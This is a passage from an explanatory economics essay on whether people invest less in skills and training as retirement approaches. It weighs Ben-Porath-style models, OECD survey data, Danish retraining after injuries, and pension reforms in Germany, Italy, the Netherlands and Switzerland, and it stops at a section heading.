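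In a simple version of his model, Heckman assumed that existing skill doesn't help people learn and never depreciates. Learning time then became negligible by age 47. When he estimated both effects from the data, it became negligible by 37. The estimates also contradicted neutrality, under which 1 percent more skill raises the output of an hour's learning by about 1 percent. He estimated a 6.7 percent decrease instead.

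Heckman doubted so extreme a number and suggested that leaving out purchased inputs such as tuition might have distorted it. The economist T. Paul Schultz, commenting on the paper, noted that average hours barely changed between ages 27 and 52, so the estimates relied heavily on men in their early twenties, some of whom were still settling into work. He also objected that Heckman had taken hours as given, although people in Heckman's model choose their hours and their learning together. Schultz called the idea that investment causes wages to vary over life "plausible but also virtually tautological" without further information. The rejection of neutrality fits Ben-Porath's earlier finding, but the estimated size of the departure is unreliable.

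Even in the simple version, the approach of retirement explains less than half of the decline in learning time. At Heckman's interest rate, a unit of skill at age 47 is still worth about 85 percent of what it would be if the worker never retired. With his other values, that loss alone would cut learning time by roughly 40 percent. The estimated time fell almost to zero, mainly because a higher wage meant giving up more pay for each hour of learning.

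### A modern estimate

Later researchers have been able to use repeated interviews with the same people and enough computing power to simulate whole careers. In *Estimation of a Life-Cycle Model with Human Capital, Labor Supply, and Retirement* (2023), Fan, Seshadri and Taber used data on about 100,000 male American high-school graduates. In their model, each man decides every year whether to work, how much of his working time to spend learning, how much to consume and when to claim his public pension. The researchers adjusted the model's parameters until the simulated careers resembled the real ones in wages, employment, consumption and pension claims.

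When Fan and colleagues followed the same men over time, hourly wages stayed almost flat between ages 50 and 65, but the share of men in work fell sharply. In their estimated model, men's skills decline over these years, which helps explain why they stop working, while their wages hold up because they spend less time learning. Among working men, human capital peaks at about age 45 and wages at about 55, a gap similar to the one Mincer found by a different method.

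The model fits these patterns only if skills depreciate by 8.7 percent a year, which is high but within the very wide range of other estimates. New skill must also respond weakly to learning time, so that men spread their learning over their careers. The strength of this response largely determines the size of the horizon effect, and estimates of it differ enormously. The last column of the table applies the reasoning of Ben-Porath's model to each estimate, holding the worker's current skill fixed.

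| Estimate | Extra skill from 1% more learning time | Depreciation a year | Fall in new skill if its value halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckman, simple version | 0.67% | None (assumed) | 76% |
| Heckman, general version | 0.99% | 0.16% | Almost 100% |
| Fan and colleagues, main version | 0.10% | 8.7% | 8% |
| Fan and colleagues, no depreciation while working | 0.65% | 6.3% when out of work | 72% |

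The fourth version fits the data worse than the third, and Fan and colleagues could not get a good fit with any value above 0.6 in their main model. If the low value is right, a shorter horizon mostly reduces the time people spend learning. Halving what skill is worth would cut learning time by about 54 percent but new skill by only 8 percent, because the first few minutes of learning produce most of the benefit.

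Fan and colleagues also simulated a 20 percent cut in public pensions. In the simulation, men worked later in life and their wages between ages 60 and 70 rose by up to 5 percent, but total investment over the career rose by only 0.12 percent. These predictions come from a fitted model that assumes the horizon effect, whereas a study of an actual reform would have to detect it.

### Other routes to the same curve

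Wages can rise quickly, level off and then fall even if nobody sets time aside to learn. With learning by doing, wages rise as people gain skill from their work, and flatten if people learn less from each further year of experience. Skill depreciation and shorter hours can then lower wages.

Job search can also produce the early part of the curve. Young workers often move to better-paid jobs, but each move makes the next offer less likely to beat their current pay. Mincer thought job search explained too little of average wage growth to replace learning as the explanation. It may matter more for differences between people. In *Anatomy of Lifetime Earnings Inequality*, Ozkan, Song and Karahan (2023) used American administrative records to estimate a model with both job moves and learning. They found that workers differ greatly in how easily they lose jobs and find new ones, and that these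 differences explain much of the gap in wage growth between some groups.

Seniority pay is harder to detect. A firm may pay people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old, to discourage them from shirking or leaving. Wages then rise with no change in skill. In 1994 Mincer called such explanations plausible but knew of no evidence on how much they mattered. Wage records alone aren't enough to find out, because that requires comparing what workers are paid with what they produce.

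### Separating training from learning by doing

Average earnings do little to distinguish Ben-Porath's model from learning by doing. Blandin (2015), in *Disciplining the Human Capital Model*, built a model that contains both as extreme cases and compared it with data from a long-running survey of American families. Both versions matched the distribution of men's earnings, hourly wages and hours. Ben-Porath's version more closely matched how much earnings growth varies between workers, where the two models' predictions differ.

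Gao and colleagues chose the opposite model, learning by doing, for a statistical reason. They found that earnings data barely constrain the parameters of Ben-Porath's model, but that data from the same American survey could determine those of a flexible learning-by-doing model. Their model is therefore easier to estimate, but it may still be wrong about how people learn.

Wage subsidies offer a sharper test because the two models predict opposite effects on learning. If people learn by giving up paid time, a subsidy makes that time more expensive to give up, so they learn less. If they learn by working, a subsidy that draws them into work also builds their skills. *Learning-By-Doing Vs. On-the-Job Training* (Heckman, Lochner and Cossa, 2002) applied this reasoning to the American earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. Its provisional evidence favoured learning by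 doing overall. But according to Fan and colleagues, that model fitted better for more educated women, and Ben-Porath's fitted better for less educated women.

Heckman, Lochner and Cossa also showed that the two models become equivalent under certain conditions on how employers price jobs, for instance if jobs where workers learn more pay correspondingly less. In that case, researchers could not tell the models apart using wages alone.

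Evidence from outside ordinary wage data suggests that people learn in both ways. *A Partial Identification Approach to Identifying the Determinants of Human Capital Accumulation* (Mehta, 2023) used a Kenyan experiment that paid teachers for results. Because the experiment randomly varied teachers' incentives, Mehta could place bounds on each kind of learning without assuming that only one existed. The teachers did learn by doing, but it is unclear how far this finding applies to other occupations.

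Separating the two kinds of learning would not be enough to measure the horizon effect, because age, experience and years to retirement move together in most earnings studies. *Heterogeneity in the Production of Human Capital* (Polachek, Das and Thamma-Apiroam, 2014) estimated Ben-Porath's model separately for each of 1,928 Americans. As the model predicts, people with higher discount rates and people whose skills depreciated faster had spent fewer years in school. But the estimates rest on the assumption that everyone expected to retire at 65, so they cannot show whether people who expected to retire earlier invested less.

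Belley (2017) came closer by comparing women who worked the same hours, some of whom later became mothers. In a pure learning-by-doing model, equal hours should bring equal wage growth. Yet the future mothers' wages grew two to three percentage points a year less than the other women's, in a sample where average growth was just over 6 percent. Women who expect to spend less time in paid work have less reason to invest in skills for it, so the horizon effect could explain the gap. But employers could also have caused it by offering less training to women they expected to leave.

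## What surveys show about training and age

Unlike pay records, surveys show directly whether people trained in the past year, whether they wanted to and who paid. They confirm that older people train less. They also help test whether this is due to something other than having less time left to benefit, such as slower learning, family duties or employers' decisions.

### How much people train at each age

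The main international source is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD last ran in 2023. Adults in 31 countries and economies took tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and answered questions about their work and education. According to the OECD's *Who is missing out?*, 51 percent of people aged 25 to 34 had taken part in job-related learning in the previous 12 months, compared with 43 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 26 percent of those aged 55 to 65. These figures cover courses that lead to a formal qualification and other organised courses or instruction. The figure for the youngest group may be too high, because the OECD could not exclude people still completing their initial education.

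The gap between the youngest and oldest groups narrowed from 30 percentage points to 24 in about a decade (the rounded figures above give 25). Later retirement could have caused this, but the narrowing is weak evidence about horizons because participation fell overall in many countries, the questions about non-formal training changed between the two rounds, and the pandemic had disrupted labour markets before the second.

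*Staying in the game* (Zakrzewska, 2025), a chapter of the OECD's Employment Outlook, used the same survey but also counted learning unrelated to work. By that measure, more than half of people aged 25 to 44 took part in learning, compared with a third of those aged 60 to 65. The sharpest drop came after 60, when many people stop working. About 45 percent of people aged 60 to 65 who still had jobs had done some non-formal training.

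That is a lot of training for people who will mostly retire within a few years, but the survey counts anyone who trained at all, whether they spent an afternoon learning new software or two years on a diploma. A short course can recoup the time and money spent on it within months, so a worker of 63 may have good reason to take one. Courses leading to a qualification usually take much longer, and only 1 percent of people aged 60 to 65 were taking one. This difference fits the horizon explanation, although older people may also avoid such courses because they already have the qualifications they need.

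### Comparing similar people

Older people differ from younger ones in more than the time they have left. For example, they have less schooling on average, and people with less schooling train less at every age. The OECD therefore estimated how large the age gap in job-related learning would be if other characteristics were the same.

| Characteristics held constant | Gap between ages 25–34 and 55–65, in percentage points |
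|---|---|
| None | 24.7 |
| Sex, education and parents' education | 18.7 |
| Sex, education, parents' education and literacy | 16.6 |
| Sex, education, parents' education, wage and industry | 13.5 |
| Sex, education, parents' education, wage and skill level of occupation | 11.8 |

Schooling and family background account for about six points of the gap. Differences in literacy account for only about two more, which is evidence that weaker basic skills are not the main reason older people train less.

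The last two rows cover only people in work. Many people in the older group have retired, and just 14 percent of adults who were neither working nor looking for work took part in job-related learning. Leaving out retired people makes the two groups more alike, but it also removes part of the horizon effect, because they have no working years left.

Zakrzewska found a smaller gap with the broader measure of training. Workers aged 55 to 65 were 7 percentage points less likely to train than workers aged 25 to 34 with the same education and occupation. They were also 14 points less likely to report learning by doing at least once a week.

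A shorter horizon does not easily explain why the gap is twice as large for learning by doing. Such learning takes no time away from work, so an older worker saves little by avoiding it. A more likely reason is that experienced workers meet fewer tasks that are new to them. Zakrzewska found that people who had been with the same employer for longer were less likely to learn by doing, even after adjusting for education, occupation and recent changes in their duties. People aged 45 to 64 also change jobs less often than those under 30 (6 percent a year, compared with 17 percent).

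The horizon could still matter indirectly. Someone about to retire has less reason to learn a new job, and if she stays in her current one, she will learn less from her work.

### Whether older people want to train

The share of people who want to train falls from around 60 percent at ages 25 to 44 to 37 percent at ages 60 to 65. Zakrzewska takes this as a sign that lower willingness is a key reason for the age gap in training. However, the figure counts everyone who trained as having wanted to, including people whose employers required it, so it falls partly because participation falls. The share of people who trained less than they wanted is a more independent measure, and it drops from 28 percent at ages 25 to 34 to 17 percent at ages 55 to 65. Older people therefore want less training as well as doing less of it.

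Becker thought the young might train more because they had fewer family duties. In the survey, people in early middle age were the most likely to say they had trained less than they wanted because they lacked time. Among those aged 35 to 44, 15 percent said this, 7 percent because of family responsibilities and 8 percent because of work. Among those aged 55 to 65, 7 percent said it, and only 2 percent cited family.

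The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* reports a similar pattern for obstacles of all kinds. The oldest group was 8 to 9 percentage points less likely than the youngest to report an obstacle, after adjustment for education, wages and other characteristics. The survey records obstacles only for people who wanted more training, so some of this difference reflects older people's weaker desire to train. Even so, a lack of time cannot explain why older people participate least, because they are also the least likely to report it as an obstacle.

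Older people want less training, but this could have several causes. A 62-year-old may think a course would not benefit her enough before she retires. She may also doubt that she could keep up, or expect the course to be useless because earlier ones were. The OECD warns that about half of all adults neither train nor want to, and that past exclusion and irrelevant courses may be partly responsible. Some people also have reasons to train that do not depend on the years they have left. Nearly a quarter of those who took non-formal, work-related courses said they did so mainly out of personal interest.

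### What employers decide

Employers paid at least part of the cost of more than half of the non-formal training in the survey, but they helped to fund training for a smaller share of older workers. About 35 percent of employed people aged 30 to 44 had received training that an employer helped to fund, compared with 29 percent at ages 55 to 59 and 25 percent at ages 60 to 65. These figures include only training that took place, so they do not show how often employers turned down requests or older workers turned down offers.

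Firms have reason to consider how long they will benefit from training a worker. In studies that Zakrzewska cites, French firms captured 70 percent of the returns to the training they sponsored, and Swedish firms 65 percent. But in a review for IZA World of Labor, the economist Matteo Picchio notes that employers expect older workers to leave sooner, although older workers are less likely to leave than younger ones. A manager who makes this mistake is still considering how long the worker will stay, but underestimates it.

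Managers may also underestimate how well older people learn. In surveys about hiring, employers expected applicants over 45 to have less suitable skills and to be less willing to learn. When researchers sent out applications with the same qualifications and experience, 50-year-olds received fewer interview invitations than younger applicants. Both findings concern hiring, and managers may judge their own staff more fairly. But the findings do show that employers could cause an age gap in training even if every worker had the same number of years left to work.

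If firms avoid training older staff because there is too little time to recover the cost, subsidies should lead them to train more. The Netherlands introduced a tax advantage in 1998 for firms that trained workers over 40, but abolished it in 2004, mainly because firms did not change their behaviour and low-skilled workers struggled with the courses. Picchio also cites a study of Italian tax incentives that found no effect on training among workers in their fifties. Direct grants and vouchers in several countries, including a German programme for workers over 45, did raise participation. Firms can claim a tax break for training they would have provided anyway, so the Dutch and Italian failures do not prove that firms ignore costs and returns.

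### Why graduates keep training until their mid-fifties

Among people with a university degree or other tertiary qualification, about 60 percent take part in non-formal training at every age from 25 to 54. Participation then falls but is still 49 percent at ages 60 to 65. In the population as a whole, the decline begins about ten years earlier. Among people who did not complete upper secondary school, participation starts lower and falls to 9 percent by ages 60 to 65.

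The horizon effect predicts that training in skills that go out of date quickly will decline only late in a career. Suppose a skill loses 20 percent of its value a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. By Ben-Porath's formula, a graduate of 54 who will retire at 65 still gets 94 percent of what the skill would be worth to her if she never retired. At 62 she gets only 53 percent. If the skill instead lost only 3 percent a year, she would get 59 percent at age 54. Graduates' steady participation in training would therefore make sense if much of it keeps them up to date with new software, rules or methods. The survey does not measure how long the skills last, so this explanation remains untested.

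Less educated workers may also have shorter careers ahead of them. In a European survey, more than 30 percent of workers in physically demanding occupations said they would not be able to keep working until 60, compared with 20 percent of professionals and clerical workers. A 50-year-old builder who expects his back to give out in eight years has fewer working years left than an accountant of the same age.

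But graduates differ in other ways that would keep them training. Their jobs change more, their employers invest more in training, and their literacy and numeracy hold up better with age. Learning by doing, by contrast, declines gradually throughout working life at every level of education. This fits a steady loss of novelty at work better than an effect of having less time left to work, which would matter mainly near retirement.

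### Comparing countries with different retirement ages

If people train less because retirement is near, the age gap in training should be smaller in countries where people work longer. Zakrzewska compared the gap in non-formal training with the average age at which people actually leave the labour force. The gap was larger where people left earlier, especially among women. In Poland, Slovakia and Austria, where women left at 61 or 62 on average, women aged 55 to 65 trained at less than half the rate of people aged 25 to 54. In Korea, where women left at 67, the gap was only 11 percentage points.

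The Korean example is weaker than it looks, because Koreans of all ages train relatively little, which limits how large the gap in percentage points can be. In relative terms, Korea has one of the largest age gaps in the survey. In the OECD's figures for job-related learning by both sexes, Koreans aged 55 to 65 are only about a third as likely to take part as those aged 25 to 34, and the ratios in Austria and Poland are similar.

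Even a consistent pattern across countries could have other causes. Where people retire early, more of those aged 55 to 65 are out of work, and people without jobs train less. Older people also have less schooling than younger people, and the gap is larger in some countries than in others. Training may also lead people to retire later. Changes to pension rules within one country provide better evidence.

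### Whether learning gets harder

Training would also decline with age if older people learned more slowly, because it would take them longer. Older people had weaker basic skills in the survey's 2023 tests, where those aged 60 to 65 scored 12 percent lower in literacy and 10 percent lower in numeracy than those aged 25 to 29. Some of this difference comes from the schooling each generation received, so Zakrzewska also tracked birth cohorts from 2012 to 2023. Literacy fell by 5 percent among people who were 25 to 29 in 2012 and by 9 percent among those who were 50 to 54.

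These comparisons use different samples of people, and the two rounds of tests were not identical. Average scores also fell over the period, which is why even people in their thirties appear to have lost skill. The older group's faster decline is therefore better evidence of an effect of ageing than the fact that its scores fell.

In *Age and cognitive skills*, Hanushek and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by using results from German adults who took the tests in 2012 and again in 2015. Zakrzewska reports that they found literacy peaked at about 41 and numeracy at about 46, and that the later decline differed between occupations. Across countries, Zakrzewska also found that literacy fell over the decade by at least 9 percent among cleaners, machine operators and building workers, but by no more than 4 percent in various professional and managerial jobs.

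The German study's subtitle, *Use it or lose it*, suggests that practice maintains skills, which would explain why occupation matters. If so, weaker skills could be a result of less training as well as a cause of it. In Ben-Porath's model, a person who learns less as retirement approaches may stop replacing the skills she loses. Lower test scores at 60 are therefore compatible with both the horizon explanation and its rival.

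A literacy test also measures what people can do now rather than how fast they can learn. Picchio reviews experiments in which older and younger workers received the same job-related training. The older workers took longer and scored lower afterwards, especially when the task was unfamiliar. They did better when they could set their own pace and when the material related to their jobs. Zakrzewska is more cautious and says the evidence that older workers do worse after training is limited to software courses.

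It is also uncertain when learning begins to slow. Studies that compare people of different ages usually find that reasoning and memory decline from the twenties or thirties, but they mix ageing with differences between generations. Studies that follow the same people over time often find little decline before 60, but people who do badly tend to drop out, and the others improve with practice at the tests. If the decline does start early, slower learning alone cannot easily explain why graduates train as much at 54 as at 30. If it starts around 60, learning slows at about the same age as retirement approaches, which makes the two explanations very hard to separate.

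### Retraining after an injury in Denmark

Short courses are a poor test of the horizon effect because they pay off quickly. Moving to a new occupation is a larger investment, and older workers do it less. When employment of handicraft workers fell by 20 percent over a decade, their average age rose by 2.4 years, which suggests that younger people left the trade or didn't enter it. But older workers may have stayed because they had stronger job protection, more skills useful only in that trade, or less chance of being hired elsewhere.

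In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) studied Danish workers who had to consider such a move because of an accident. They used government records from 1995 to 2017 to follow people whose physical injuries had permanently reduced what they could earn. The published version covers 14,481 injuries, which happened at an average age of 43. The researchers matched each injured worker to an uninjured worker of the same age, sex, education, occupation and industry. The two groups had similar earnings before the accidents, but the injured workers' earnings then fell by about 40 percent and did not recover.

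The Danish setting weakens some of the rival explanations. Higher education is free, so injured workers do not need an employer to pay for a course. Workers who qualify for retraining benefits receive the same monthly amount as they would on disability benefits, so an older worker who would otherwise live on disability benefits gives up no more income by studying than a younger one. However, officials grant retraining benefits only when they see a realistic chance of lasting work, and they may see less chance of that for a 58-year-old.

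Older injured workers were much less likely to retrain than younger ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), a summary of the published study. About 30 percent of those in their twenties and thirties went back to education, compared with 7 percent of those in their forties and almost nobody over 50. Those who retrained mostly took bachelor's degrees lasting three to four years.

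Humlum and colleagues used a difference in Danish admission rules to measure what the degrees were worth. A qualified carpenter can enter a degree in construction architecture directly, but a landscape gardener must first complete three years of high school. Injured workers with direct access were about 10 percentage points more likely to start a degree within ten years. Those who retrained because they had this access eventually earned 25 percent more than before their injuries. Without direct access, they would have ended up on disability benefits.

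As a check, Humlum and colleagues looked at injured workers over 55, who did not retrain with or without direct access. Those with access fared about as well as those without it. This makes it more likely that the younger workers gained from the degrees themselves and not from some other advantage of having trained as carpenters.

Humlum and colleagues then estimated how many workers of each age should have retrained. Among those aged 40 to 50, only 6 percent did, yet for 34 percent, the government would have recovered the cost of tuition and benefits through higher taxes and lower benefit payments later. Zakrzewska gives this figure as 36 percent, citing an earlier draft. A retraining rate of about 39 percent would have maximised the workers' own lifetime income. Among the oldest workers, the actual rate was close to the best rate for both them and society.

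The time left until retirement can explain the oldest workers' decisions about retraining, but not those of mid-career workers. Suppose a four-year degree adds 1,000 a year to earnings until retirement at 65, with interest and depreciation together at 8 percent. At the start of the course, those gains are worth about 8,320 to a worker of 30, 6,550 at 45 and 1,940 at 58. The value falls by about a fifth between 30 and 45, but the share of workers who retrained fell by about three-quarters. A small drop in value could have a large effect if most workers were close to indifferent about whether to retrain. The Danish estimates suggest that many were not, because the next middle-aged worker who might have retrained gave up about $75,000 by not doing so.

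Humlum and colleagues estimated the returns using workers under 50, so their result for the oldest workers depends partly on the assumption that a degree would add the same amount each year for older workers until they retired. In their calculation, retraining pays less for older workers because they have fewer years left to benefit. Almost no older workers retrained, which is consistent with this calculation, but some may have decided against it because they expected to learn slowly or because nobody would hire them.

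For workers in their forties, the barriers are less clear. Cutting the journey to college by an hour would raise retraining by about three percentage points for the average injured worker. Student counsellors, caseworkers and industry experts told Humlum and colleagues that older workers often did not know which courses were open to them. Middle-aged workers may also dread going back to school, or find it hard to support a family on benefits. Any of these could keep a 45-year-old from retraining, even one who has twenty years of work left.

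## What happens to training when retirement is postponed

A survey comparing 45-year-olds with 60-year-olds can't isolate the effect of the working years they have left, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Pension reforms offer a cleaner test. When a government raises the retirement age for people born after a certain date, it lengthens their working lives without changing their memory, schooling or family duties. If they then train more than people born slightly earlier, a difference in how fast the two groups learn can't be the reason.

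A law that applies by date of birth also avoids the problem that training itself may lead people to retire later. In Montizaan, de Grip and Fouarge (2014), *Training Access, Reciprocity and Expected Retirement Age*, Dutch public-sector employees expected to retire later if their employer offered older staff more training, even if they took no courses themselves.

The test still has flaws. A later pension makes people poorer, so they may train because they need to earn more. Firms can also expect to keep older staff longer, so the firm may be the one deciding to invest in their training.

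### Two ways to measure the effect of a reform

A regression discontinuity design compares people born just before and just after a cut-off date. Researchers plot the share who trained against month of birth, fit a separate line on each side of the cut-off, and measure the gap between the lines at that point. The lines allow for gradual differences, such as people born later being slightly younger. If nothing else changed for people born after that date, the reform probably caused any jump. The method needs many people born close to the cut-off, and the result can depend on whether the lines are straight or curved.

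*Working life and human capital investment* (Gohl, Haan and colleagues, 2021) used a household panel to study a German reform that made some women wait longer for a pension. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Among women whom the reform did not affect, the share in training when interviewed fell from 2.7 percent before the reform to 0.5 percent afterwards, as they grew older. Among the slightly younger women whom it did affect, the share fell from 2.0 to 1.1 percent. The second fall was 1.3 percentage points smaller, so the reform is estimated to have raised the share in training by that amount. Looking only at the affected women would have suggested that the reform reduced training. The method assumes that without the reform, training would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

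### German women who could no longer retire at 60

German women could once claim a pension at 60 if they had paid contributions for at least 15 years, ten of them after age 40. A reform that took effect in 1999 ended this option for women born in 1952 or later, and most of them had to wait until 63. The oldest of them were about 47 at the time, so they had many years to respond. Most pension reforms raise the retirement age gradually, but this one raised it by three years at a single birth-date cutoff.

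*Working life and human capital investment* (Fürstenau, Gohl and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the German study, reports that the reform raised participation in on-the-job training by 4.4 percentage points, or 28.8 percent. The data came from the Microcensus, an annual survey of 1 percent of German households. The 2021 draft used about 28,500 responses from employed women born in 1951 and 1952, aged 53 to 59 when surveyed. The survey asked whether they had taken job-related training in the past 12 months, such as courses in computing, management or public speaking.

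The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the draft, estimates for all employed women ranged from 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the shape of the fitted lines and the characteristics held constant. Simple averages differ by much less than the published estimate. Of the women born in 1951, 15.4 percent had trained, compared with a little over 16.5 percent of those born in 1952. The published estimate therefore depends on the fitted lines being right.

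Gohl and colleagues checked the result in several ways.

- They moved the cut-off a year earlier and a year later, to dates when the pension rules did not change. Neither false cut-off produced a significant jump, so the result is unlikely to come from some general difference between people born in December and January.
- They left out women born within one or two months of the real cut-off. The estimates fell somewhat, to between 1.3 and 4.1 points, but most remained statistically significant.
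- They compared the women's education, household income, marital status and size of employer, and found no consistent jump in any of them.
- They looked at whether the reform had changed who was in work before 60. Two of their five methods suggested that employment was 2 to 3 points higher among women born after the cut-off. Since the study covers only employed women, this could have affected the result. But the additional workers would have had to train at about five times the normal rate to account for the jump in training.

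A different method, applied to the household panel, produced a similar result. After adjustment for age and for fixed differences between the women, the reform raised the share in training at the time of interview by about 2 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 431 women and the estimate is marginally significant.

The reform did not change participation in courses taken mainly for private reasons, such as music, cooking or sport. If women born in 1952 had just been keener to learn, they should have taken more of these courses too. The horizon explanation predicts this difference, because three more years of work make a management course more valuable but barely change the value of a cookery course.

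The increase in job-related training came mainly from women with degrees. In the draft, their participation rose by about 13 percentage points from a base of 32 percent. Among women without degrees, it rose by an estimated 1 point or so from a base of 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Yet the reform had increased employment at ages 60 to 62 by similar amounts in both groups, so a longer career was not enough to clearly increase training among women without degrees. They may have found courses harder, had fewer useful ones available, or worked for employers who did not offer them.

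Women without degrees may still have responded to their longer horizon. The margin of error allows for a rise of nearly 4 points, about a third of their starting rate, so the proportional effect could be as large as the overall average.

The 4.4-point effect on training also seems large given how many women actually worked longer. In the household panel, the reform increased the share still working after 60 by about 15 percentage points. If only the women who worked longer because of the reform had responded, about three in ten of them would have had to train in a given year as a result, on top of those who would have trained anyway. Other women may have trained because they expected to work longer and then didn't, or the true effect may be smaller.

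### Two reforms in Italy

Until 1995, Italian men who had started work at 15 in the private sector could retire at 50, after 35 years of contributions. A series of reforms introduced a minimum age of 52 in 1996 and raised it to 57 by 2002. In *The Side Effect of Pension Reforms on Training*, Brunello and Comi (2013) followed 347 men from age 40 to 56. Those born between 1942 and 1944 were unaffected by the new rules, while among those born between 1945 and 1950, the later-born faced stricter rules. Each year added to the minimum age raised the share of men who trained in a given year by 6.9 to 10.7 percent.

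These percentages sound large because only 2 percent of the men trained in an average year. Each added year of work raised participation by about 0.14 to 0.22 percentage points. In a much larger labour force survey, Brunello and Comi found an increase of 4.5 percent, although that survey recorded only training in the previous four weeks.

Training was also becoming more common for other reasons, including new subsidies. The lower estimate of 6.9 percent accounts for subsidies and tax breaks. Brunello and Comi could not fully separate the effects of the reforms from those of other changes in the same years, so their design is weaker than the German one. They found no significant effect of the subsidies on these men's training, so the prospect of a longer career may have influenced the men more than lower course fees did.

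In December 2011, during a debt crisis, Italy tightened its pension rules again. The new rules took effect within days, before workers or firms could prepare. In *Late-in-life investments in human capital*, Chinetti (2022) studied people aged 40 to 64 who were not yet eligible for a pension under either the old or the new rules. The reform delayed their retirement by two to seven years, depending on their age, sex, sector and past contributions. Chinetti compared how training changed among people with longer and shorter delays.

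Each added year raised participation in training by 0.7 percentage points, or 1.7 percent. The effect was larger for men, at 0.9 points. Women showed no significant effect overall, although the reform generally delayed their retirement by more than men's. Training rose by 1.3 points among married women and did not change among other women, possibly because married women had previously had less incentive to invest in a career. But Chinetti tested many subgroups, so some differences between them will have arisen by chance. In some of the groups of women, training was also following different trends before the reform, which weakens the comparison.

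### Dutch men born in 1949 and 1950

The Netherlands reformed public-sector pensions in 2006. Men born in 1949 could still retire at 62 years and three months on 70 percent of their pay, but an average worker born in 1950 had to wait another 13 months to receive the same percentage. For *The effects of pension rights and retirement age on training participation*, Montizaan, Cörvers and de Grip (2008) surveyed about 7,000 of these men in 2007. The men had understood the change, as those born in 1950 expected to retire about ten months later than those born in 1949.

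In 2006, 54 percent of the older group and 57 percent of the younger group had taken a course that was useful for their job. With other characteristics held constant, the difference was 3.2 percentage points. Among men born within six months of the cut-off, it was 2.6 points, but in that smaller sample the difference was not statistically significant. The groups differed in age by a year on average, which may account for a small part of the gap.

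Course length provides a more specific test. The reform had no detectable effect on participation in courses of up to 48 hours, but it raised participation in longer ones by 2.7 points. This fits the horizon explanation, since a short course can be worth taking even for someone about to retire. General enthusiasm for learning would not obviously raise participation in long courses more than in short ones.

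The later version of the study, *The Effects of Pension Rights and Retirement Age on Training Participation* (Montizaan, Cörvers and de Grip, 2009), reported an effect only among employees of large organisations. The Dutch result therefore does not show that older men generally train more when they have to work longer. Large employers may offer more courses or be more willing to invest in staff they expect to keep.

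### Switzerland

In *Endogenous aging* (2017), Bauer and Eichenberger studied the effects of Switzerland raising women's retirement age from 63 to 64. They found that women took part in more training, became more involved in their jobs and received more support from colleagues. The women also spent less time on leisure and more on work. If colleagues gave more support because helping someone is more worthwhile when she will stay longer, then the effect of postponing retirement may depend partly on how long colleagues expect a worker to stay, as well as on her own plans.

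A second Swiss reform shortened careers instead, lowering construction workers' retirement age from 65 to 60. Eichenberger and Bauer (2018), in *Worsening Workers' Health by Lowering Retirement Age*, expected investment in these workers to fall. They compared the construction workers with other manual workers and found that sickness absence at ages 56 to 60 rose from 3.2 to 5.6 percent, and the share with health problems rose from 9 to 12.7 percent. Workers and employers may have taken less care of the workers' health because they needed it for fewer years. But the link to investment is indirect, and the result gives little evidence about whether people would also learn less.

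### The effect of one added year

The table divides the German and Dutch effects by the length of the delay to make them comparable with the Italian ones.

| Reform | People studied | Share who trained in a year | Increase per added year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1999 | Employed women, 53–59 | 15% | 1.5 points (about 10%) |
| Italy, 1996–2002 | Private-sector men, 40–56 | 2% | 0.14–0.22 points (6.9–10.7%) |
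| Italy, 2011 | Men and women, 40–64 | About 40% | 0.7 points (1.7%) |
| Netherlands, 2006 | Public-sector men, 56–57 | 54% | 3 points (about 5.5%) |

The ranking of the effects depends on the unit. The first Italian reform has one of the largest effects in percentage terms and the smallest in percentage points. The surveys also define training differently, and postponing retirement by a year in law does not always lead people to work a year longer.

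Ben-Porath's model gives a rough benchmark for the measured effects. With interest and depreciation together at 8 percent, working one more year raises the value of a new skill by about 16 percent for someone with five years left, 6 percent for someone with ten and 2 percent for someone with twenty. Most of the measured effects are roughly this size, but the comparison is loose because the model predicts how much people learn, while the surveys count how many people took any course.

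### Why the oldest workers did not respond most

The evidence does not show the strongest response among people close to retirement, although the same calculation predicts it. After the 2011 Italian reform, each added year raised training by 1.3 points at ages 40 to 47 and by 0.7 points at ages 48 to 56, but had no significant effect at ages 57 to 64. In the German panel, the estimate was 2.6 points for women up to 55 and a statistically insignificant 1.7 points for those aged 55 to 59. Brunello and Comi found no significant difference between men in their forties and men in their fifties.

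Chinetti treats the weaker response of the oldest workers as reassuring, as do Gohl and colleagues. They argue that an effect found only among the oldest would have contradicted the theory, since younger workers have longer to benefit from training. But having longer to benefit is a reason to train more in general, not to respond more strongly to a reform, because one more year should change little for someone who already has 20 left.

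The model could fit these results if it dropped the assumption that people can buy learning in tiny amounts. Suppose a qualification takes 12 years to pay for itself. A reform that adds four years makes it worthwhile for someone who previously had ten years left, but not for someone who had three. The oldest workers might then respond less than the middle-aged. Slower learning or employers' low expectations could also hold the oldest workers back. The age pattern is a problem for the simplest version of the horizon explanation, though the small samples make the pattern uncertain.

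### Whether workers or employers responded

The German data do not show whether workers or firms drove the increase. Gohl, Haan and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in an early draft that they could not see who had initiated or paid for the training. The estimates were slightly larger in firms with fewer than 50 employees, but the difference was within the margin of error, so firm size does not settle the question either.

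German firms did respond to the reform in other ways. *Increasing the retirement age* (Sturm, 2025) found that firms with affected women kept many more female employees aged 60 to 62, hired fewer new people and gave somewhat fewer pay rises to existing staff. The response depended on how much firm-specific knowledge an occupation required. Firms that keep more older women and hire fewer newcomers have a reason to keep the older women's skills up to date, but Sturm's results concern hiring and pay and do not show whether firms did so.

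The best evidence that workers themselves respond comes from the 2011 Italian reform. Each year that retirement was postponed raised training among the self-employed, who have no employer to decide for them, by 1.5 percentage points, or about 4 percent. The effect among public and private employees was not significant. Each added year also lowered the chance that an employer had sponsored a person's training by 0.8 percentage points. Firms apparently did not drive the increase, although people also became no more likely to pay for courses themselves.

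The Dutch result points more towards employers, since training rose only among staff of large organisations. But a worker who wants to train may also find it easier in a large organisation that already runs courses. Across the reforms, training tends to rise when careers lengthen, and the result for the Italian self-employed suggests that some of this increase is the worker's own choice. It is not known how much of the rest is due to workers and how much to firms.

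### Early retirees who took more courses

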